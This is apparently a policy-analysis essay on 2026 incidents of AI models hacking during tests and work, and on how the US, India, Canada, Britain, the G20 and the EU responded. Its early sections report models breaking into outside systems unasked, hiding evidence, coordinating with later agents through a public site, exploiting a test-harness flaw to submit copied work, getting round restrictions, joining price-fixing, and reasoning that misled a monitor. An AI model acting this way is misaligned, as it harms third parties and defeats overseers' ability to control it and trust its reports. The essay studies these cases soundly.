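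In August the testers could not tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). They replayed the scenario and published the results in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. Confusion about what was real therefore does little to excuse the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had improved.

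Anthropic had stressed that in its own four cases Claude never hid evidence or worked with other agents. In the British test, Mythos 5 did both. One agent left instructions and accounts on a public site, and later agents found and used them. In October, Anthropic described the model's conduct in that test as "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Hacking during other work

Most of these cases began with a hacking test, as did the break-in Meta disclosed in August at another company, which it has not named. A skeptic can fairly object that somebody told these models to hack, and they hacked more than they should have.

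The Australian case is harder for the skeptic to dismiss. In June, an OpenAI model researching public healthcare costs got into non-public parts of a government website for Medicare statistics, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking in late September. Neither side has found any sign that it reached patients' records. The research was part of an exercise for rating models, according to AFP's report in Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*.

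The harm was slight, and a public statistics site is among the least sensitive targets a government has. But no one had instructed the model to attack anything.

OpenAI found a similar case in its training records. An agent told to recreate a program exploited an unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied the original and submitted the copy. Fortune (2026) describes another OpenAI model that got around its restrictions to post test results on the public site GitHub instead of an internal Slack channel. Neither incident did much damage, but both suggest that a model can treat a security barrier like any other obstacle to finishing a task, whatever the task is.

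### How close this came to loss of control

The models of 2026 met the first half of the definition of loss of control, because they acted against their developers' intentions. But people did stop them, though often late. The British institute took an hour to do so. OpenAI's agents had been misusing the software store for about two months before anyone understood the scale, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover what Opus 4.6 had done.

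The failed clean-up at OpenAI comes closest to a case of models that people could not stop, since staff intervened and the agents were back within days. But the people who led the July response did not know about the message board, which another internal team had seen in late May. That was a failure of communication between staff, which is easier to fix than a model that people cannot control.

The breaches show that training can leave a model with unwanted tendencies and that its developers can miss them. Both points were open to doubt in 2025. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce its research model. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One type of monitor that Anthropic has since developed would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude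 that nothing was real. No one has yet proven that a model could do great harm before being stopped.

By August 2026, real events had provided solid evidence for much of a risk that Trump's officials had left off their list. If they had left it off only because the evidence was thin, they now had a reason to add it.

### What American officials called it

Albanese called the Medicare breach a hack. The British institute wrote about autonomy and deception, while OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about misalignment. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saw a lesson about defense and argued for broad access to AI "for every defender, everywhere".

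American officials have rarely described the breaches in public. The disclosures rattled policymakers, according to The Record, but Trump's remarks on September 29 were mostly about people. He expected companies to use their models for good, and when someone did not, "I believe we are going to nab them." Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do this. This is a sensible answer to criminals who use AI, but it does not address the Hugging Face breach, where there was no one to arrest.

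### The September accord

Trump made those remarks after a White House lunch with technology executives. He and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) had just signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of text and a page of signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
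2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as risks. Lutnick gave the same three examples in June 2025. The accord adds a new concern, saying that companies should ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

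The signatories therefore treated the breaches as failures of internal control, much as a company treats errors in its accounts, rather than strictly as cyber incidents or safety failures. Still, a document that Trump signed now asked companies to monitor alignment, a term associated with the people his officials had called doomers. Hacking is the only misbehavior by a model that the document specifically mentions.

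The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, though under its text laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg also called it "a start".

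The obvious difficulty with leaving the matter to the companies was that a team that finds problems is of little use if its bosses can ignore it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The outside auditor and the board committee are a reasonable remedy, provided they are really independent.

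Trump signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and the June order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so he reacted to models that misbehaved almost as quickly as to models that could help hackers. But he was also under political pressure. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans in a September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and that congressional elections were five weeks away. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who was at the lunch, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. A pact without enforcement suited Trump, who wanted to reassure voters and keep the industry's support.

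The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Researchers normally use "super intelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and the term appears in many warnings about extinction. Officials were using it for AI in general. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to an "era of super intelligence", and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that the term refers broadly to AI in the accord. The order is therefore no evidence that the government had come to share those warnings. It may also cause confusion, because an official who mentions the risks of super intelligence could now mean the risks of any AI system, including a chatbot.

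### From the accord to December

In early December the six signatories agreed on deadlines with Trump's new task force. By December 31, each would form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each would set minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The promises remained voluntary and included no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

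The government agreed that companies should watch for models that act on their own, but it did not claim any power to act against such a model. Even libertarians could accept this. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord in many ways a positive step, though it left questions open.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier developers to conduct risk assessments and undergo outside testing, and would let the government block training runs it judged too dangerous. He did not ask for a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry has shaped to suit itself, typically by putting smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

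Sacks has a case. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Basu reports that its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A company of that size can easily pay for mandatory assessments. If officials blocked a rival's training run, Anthropic might keep its lead for longer. But Anthropic trains some of the most capable models in the world, so it would be among the first companies that officials could block. It had already been subject to such a power in June, when it lost two models to a government order. A rule that applies only to frontier developers would also leave most small companies alone.

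The charge is about Amodei's motives, while the breaches bear on the merits of the plan and support part of it. Most happened during training or internal tests, before release, and the model behind the Hugging Face breach was never going to be released. A review shortly before release, such as the one in the June order, would have come too late or not at all. That is a good argument for letting someone outside the company examine models earlier.

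It is a weaker argument for a power to block training. To use that power, officials must be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and Anthropic's own tests had failed to do this for Mythos 5. Until the tests improve, officials would be stopping expensive projects on disputed evidence, which is the kind of discretion that critics of the June export controls already feared.

### Whether hacking opened the door

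One reason to think that concern about hacking brought the issue of losing control of AI into American policy is how the breaches came to light. Breaking into a computer sets off alarms and leaves a victim with reason to complain. If OpenAI's agents had only cheated on their tests, few people outside the company would have heard of it, and Trump would probably not have signed anything that mentions alignment. Officials could respond to compromised servers without first accepting a theory about rogue AI.

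Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach accuse OpenAI of violating a California computer-fraud statute and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense. If the court agrees, a law written for human hackers could make developers in the state liable for hacking that their models do without being told to.

The opposing argument is that people who see the problem as hacking will respond only with defenses against hacking. The British institute is tightening its controls on internet access and adding live monitoring, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four breaches. These are good measures, but they don't change the model's tendencies. Anthropic acknowledges this and argues that Claude should behave well even when the other safeguards fail.

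Those tendencies need not involve computers. In a simulated business, Anthropic's Fable 5 found reasons to join in price-fixing, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Anthropic counts this as a milder form of the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 breach. Because no hacking was involved, the accord's clause on unintended access would not apply, and the June order's classified test of hacking skill would not detect the behavior. That test could easily give Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, similar scores, even though Mythos 5 took the harmful action more than twice as often in Anthropic's simulation.

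The second case better describes the government's formal powers. Hacking got the president's attention, but at the end of 2026 the only threshold in federal policy was still based on what a model can do for a person who wants to break into a system. The auditors whom the companies promised to hire could change that in practice. The accord calls for them to assess whether a company's controls work, but it doesn't specify whether they will examine only the safeguards that contain a model or also what the model does when it finds a gap in them.

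## Other governments that resist broad AI regulation

The US government's special concern with hacking may be a product of American politics, or it may be shared by any government that dislikes AI regulation but worries about security. Comparing other governments could help show which is right, but few both reject general AI safety rules and treat AI as a matter of state security and rivalry. India came closest at the end of 2025, but then began to change its position on regulation.

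### India

On December 19, 2025, a minister told the upper house of India's parliament that "a new horizontal AI law is not required at this stage", according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). A horizontal law covers AI in every sector. The guidelines India had published in November created no audits, appeals or oversight bodies. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own sectors, using information technology and data protection laws.

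That is close to the Trump administration's position on new law, but in the same statement Indian officials acknowledged the risks of bias, discrimination, exclusion and lack of transparency. They also insisted that the guidelines do not allow companies to deploy high-risk systems without restriction, though it is hard to see what would stop them where no existing law applied. In February 2026 India also made binding rules on deepfakes, which apply to online platforms, not to AI developers. *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes these rules as the country's first binding obligations specific to AI.

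A little over two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, India's Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman and IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw met the country's commercial banks to discuss how attackers might use such models to exploit software flaws. Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). She asked the banks' association to build a joint response mechanism and told banks to report suspicious activity immediately to CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team. On April 26, CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory that named Mythos and GPT-5.5, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*.

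CERT-In explained its reasoning a month later in its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). Its main argument is that organizations that check their systems only periodically will leave flaws open for too long if attackers can find and exploit them faster. CERT-In therefore recommends continuous monitoring, rapid repair and giving each user as little access as possible. It also advises organizations to assume that an intruder will get in at some point. It warns that AI could let unskilled people launch sophisticated attacks, and that more autonomous systems could carry out several stages of an attack by themselves.

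The blueprint is advice that organizations are "encouraged" to follow, and it puts no duty on the companies that build the models. CERT-In lists national security last among five possible consequences of an attack on vital infrastructure, after disruption, stolen information, fraud and the loss of critical services. It also treats deepfake impersonation and AI-written exploits as parts of the same threat, while American officials address them in separate policies.

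India's response to AI-enabled hacking looks much like the defensive half of Trump's June 2026 order, but it lacks the order's review of models before release. India would have had difficulty running such a review, whatever its officials thought of the idea, because both models in the April advisory came from American companies.

India's position on regulation began to change soon afterwards. Vaishnaw said in a June 11 interview that India needed a new AI law because its Information Technology Act dates from 2000 and the world of AI is very different, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* reports that the most senior civil servant in his ministry also said it was probably time to consider separate AI regulation. By October 8, Vaishnaw was promising a consultation paper within a month as the basis for future rules.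 The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reports that the consultation paper would cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users and psychological disorders, and that he expected industry to take the main responsibility for the risks.

On October 23 he said outright that AI's risks now warranted a law. He did not explain what had changed, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The consultation paper was still unpublished on December 6, and his ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

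Deepfakes are at least as good an explanation for the call for a law in June as the alarm about hacking in April. Vaishnaw called them a major focus of the planned paper, and India had been tightening its rules on them before anyone outside Anthropic knew much about Mythos. Still, the sequence shows that a government can respond to AI-enabled hacking with narrow defensive measures and later consider much broader rules.

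India therefore met the first test, rejecting a general AI law, only until June 2026. It partly meets the second, because its ministers clearly saw AI as a security matter, but in April and May they spoke about banks and infrastructure and said little about rivalry between states.

### Canada, Britain and two cyber agencies

Canada is a weaker example. A proposed general law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, but that is poor evidence that the government opposes its contents. On June 4, 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy that includes sovereign computing infrastructure and a national supercomputer. It also aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The strategy treats dependence on foreign cloud companies as a vulnerability, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney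 compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. So Canada treats AI partly as a matter of national security, or at least of sovereignty. The Bank of Canada was also among the first to act on AI-enabled hacking, meeting with the major banks three days after Anthropic's announcement.

Britain also fits only in part. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Trump's officials drew a similar distinction later that year. The institute then tested Mythos and later models for hacking ability. But on November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. His concern extends well beyond hacking to the danger that American officials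 left off their 2025 list. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which postpones general rules without rejecting them.

Singapore and New Zealand are smaller countries that do not compete with China for leadership in AI, so they help test whether rivalry with China is needed to explain concern about hacking. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) on April 15, eight days after the Mythos announcement. The advisory warned that frontier models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours. Prompted by the discussion of Mythos, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice to senior leaders in *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*.

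These advisories are evidence that a government can worry about AI-enabled hacking without a rivalry with China. But they provide little evidence about deregulation, because warning people about new threats is a cyber agency's job, and it would presumably do so whatever its government thought of AI laws.

Finance officials were prominent almost everywhere. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent summoned the banks in Washington, as did the finance minister in Delhi and the central banks in Ottawa and London. Banks depend on much old software, and a long outage at one bank can spread to others. The officials responsible for financial stability already had contacts at the banks and the standing to call a meeting. This supports the explanation that hacking fitted existing institutions, without relying on the particular history of American agencies.

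### Allies who lost access

Until June 2026, these governments worried mainly about who might use the new models to attack them. Then Lutnick barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and these governments also had to worry about losing access to the models.

Carney responded two days later, speaking to reporters in Ireland on June 14. Some accounts connect his warning with the G7 summit in Évian, France, which opened the next day. He said the situation could happen "with over-reliance on certain models", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). "Nobody's done anything wrong", he added, but countries would be doing something wrong if they simply accepted the situation and didn't diversify. He also compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, during which he ran Canada's central bank, and spoke of "model risk", banks'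 term for the danger of relying on a faulty model.

His refusal to blame anyone was diplomatic, but it also made the warning more general. A country that depends on two or three foreign companies for its cyber defense faces the risk he warned about whoever is in office in Washington, even if officials there make every decision in good faith.

India joined a select group of countries with access to Mythos Preview in early June, according to the Indian news site The Wire. Days later, Lutnick's order cut India off from that model's successor, though Anthropic said the order did not affect its older models. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the IDSA, a defense think tank in Delhi, describes the resulting "asymmetry in access" as a problem for a country that still has to modernize or replace many old systems.

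American officials assured India that it would keep its access to advanced AI, according to the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. The entry classifies a sudden cutoff as a hazard because it could paralyze public utilities and financial systems that relied on the models.

The assurance does not seem to have resolved India's concerns. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that India's IT ministry began testing critical code with other frontier models and sped up work on Indian ones. The article appeared on July 6, almost a week after Lutnick had lifted the controls, which suggests that the ministry wanted more than a temporary replacement.

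At the G7 summit, leaders discussed letting selected "trusted partners" outside the United States use the most advanced American models, according to three diplomatic sources cited by Rose, Rinke and Payne in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. French President Emmanuel Macron led the talks and planned to push for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). He had already discussed options with Amodei and arranged separate meetings with executives from OpenAI and Meta.

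According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, the French worried that attackers might use the models and that allies might be unable to use them to protect their energy, water, communications and health networks. The trusted-partner stage in Trump's June order follows the same reasoning, but the French counted allied governments among the defenders.

The leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes commitments on children's safety and discussions about supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information on incidents, but no agreement on access to models. Two weeks later, Lutnick removed the immediate problem by lifting the controls, but he did so without any agreement with the allies, who had no more say in the models' return than in their removal.

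The cheapest way for Canada or India to diversify would be to use open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are downloaded. The best of those are Chinese, so a restriction that Lutnick justified by the risk of models reaching foreign military intelligence services also gave friendly countries a reason to use a rival's technology. There is no sign yet that Canada or India is doing this for cyber defense. Both say they want to build their own models, but that takes years, and hospitals and banks need to find their security flaws now.

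The restrictions may also have led other governments to treat AI as a matter of state security, as the American government does. Eight days before Lutnick's order, Canada had called dependence on foreign cloud companies a vulnerability, and the order was a clear example of it. A government is more likely to see AI this way after another state has switched off its tools overnight, whatever it thinks about AI safety laws.

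### The Carolina Principles

In September the United States tried to persuade the rest of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to adopt its approach to regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce and the White House science office hosted the ministers for two days in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, according to the department's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The day before the meeting ended, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official's plan to press member countries not to set up new AI oversight bodies. On September 2 Lutnick announced that every member, including China, Russia and the European Union, had endorsed the Carolina Principles.

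The principles are not binding. G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains 24 of them, arranged by the stages of a technology's life:

- Seven concern research, such as simpler grant procedures and more private investment.
- Eight concern testing and sale, including regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under supervision with some rules suspended.
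- Nine concern wider use, and most of the advice about regulation is here.

Ministers agreed to apply existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate" and to make new rules only for novel problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They also agreed to consider what a country loses when it adopts a technology late or not at all.

The principles do not mention cyber risk. They do not mention artificial intelligence either, since they cover emerging technologies in general. They call several times for technology to be "secure", but the word "security" appears only once, in a list of laws that people should respect when they share results from abandoned research projects. The ministers also issued a longer statement, G20 (2026), which discusses AI. It covers public services, workers' skills, copyright, technical standards and supply chains, and repeatedly calls for "secure and trustworthy"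 AI. It does not mention people using AI to hack, or AI systems that hack on their own.

News reports overstated how closely the principles follow the American position. Ministers agreed to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg story. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) describes a preference for rules about demonstrated harms over rules about hypothetical risks, the same distinction Lutnick drew in 2025. Neither commitment is in the principles. The reporters may have relied on American officials' descriptions of them. It seems that Washington asked members to promise not to create new regulators, but they agreed instead to use existing ones where that makes sense.

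A government can easily keep that promise and still regulate AI. India endorsed the principles in September and announced plans for AI rules five weeks later, which is consistent if Indian officials think AI raises problems that older laws miss. The ministers also affirmed each member's right to make its own policies. Endorsing the principles is therefore almost no evidence that a government favors deregulation.

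The United States had gathered similar support in June, when it and 34 other countries signed a statement favoring a pro-growth approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most governments wanted more AI at the time. In consultations before a July United Nations meeting on AI, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

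The principles may have omitted hacking because the ministers were writing about growth, or because China, Russia and the United States accuse one another of hacking and would have struggled to agree on wording. G20 finance officials again took up the subject, but kept to ordinary crime and cyber defense. Finance ministers and central bankers met in Asheville, also in North Carolina, on August 31 and September 1, and discussed AI's potential to improve cyber resilience and its use in fraud, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards*.

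### The European Union as a comparison

The European Union has the kind of broad AI law, covering many types of harm, that the Trump administration says it wants to avoid. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice that explains how to do this, published in July 2025, lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. The EU and the Trump administration thus both identify hacking as a risk from AI.

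Europe has loosened its rules too. According to Tanner and colleagues, it has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, by 16 months, although the act's transparency rules took effect on August 2, 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, still defended the European approach in Chapel Hill. She said the United States was reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). She was partly right about the states, but Trump's officials were trying to override their laws. She also raised the recent attacks by AI models acting on their own, which the documents approved by the ministers did not mention.

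| Danger | United States | India | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Model tests; voluntary review before release | Meetings with banks; CERT-In advice | A systemic risk that developers must assess |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Model tests; plan to screen DNA orders | Absent from the December 2025 statement | A systemic risk |
| Loss of control | Absent from the 2025 lists; one clause in the September 2026 accord | Minister wants human oversight | A systemic risk |
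| Discrimination | References to diversity and inclusion removed from federal guidance | Named as a risk; existing laws apply | Binding duties, now delayed |
| Deepfakes | Law against sexually explicit ones | Platforms must remove flagged content within three hours | Transparency rules |

Every government in the table accepts that AI-enabled hacking is a problem, so this concern cannot distinguish the governments that oppose broad regulation. The United States differs from Britain and India in the concerns it rejects. Its officials declined to pass a law against discrimination by AI and also told their own standards institute to stop writing about diversity. Britain took a milder step in 2025 by removing bias as a topic from its institute's work. India does not fit this pattern well. It opposed a general law throughout the Trump administration's time in office that year, but it named discrimination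 as one of AI's risks in the same statement in which it rejected the law.

Opposing a general AI law is thus different from refusing to recognize particular harms, and only the refusal clearly sets the Trump administration apart. Three or four governments are too few to show a pattern, and Britain may resemble the United States partly because it wants to stay close to Washington. The difference still has practical effects. Indian officials had said only that a law was unnecessary "at this stage", so Vaishnaw could call for one six months later without contradicting what his government had said about the risks. An American official who wanted to add discrimination to the list of AI dangers would first have to argue that it belonged there.
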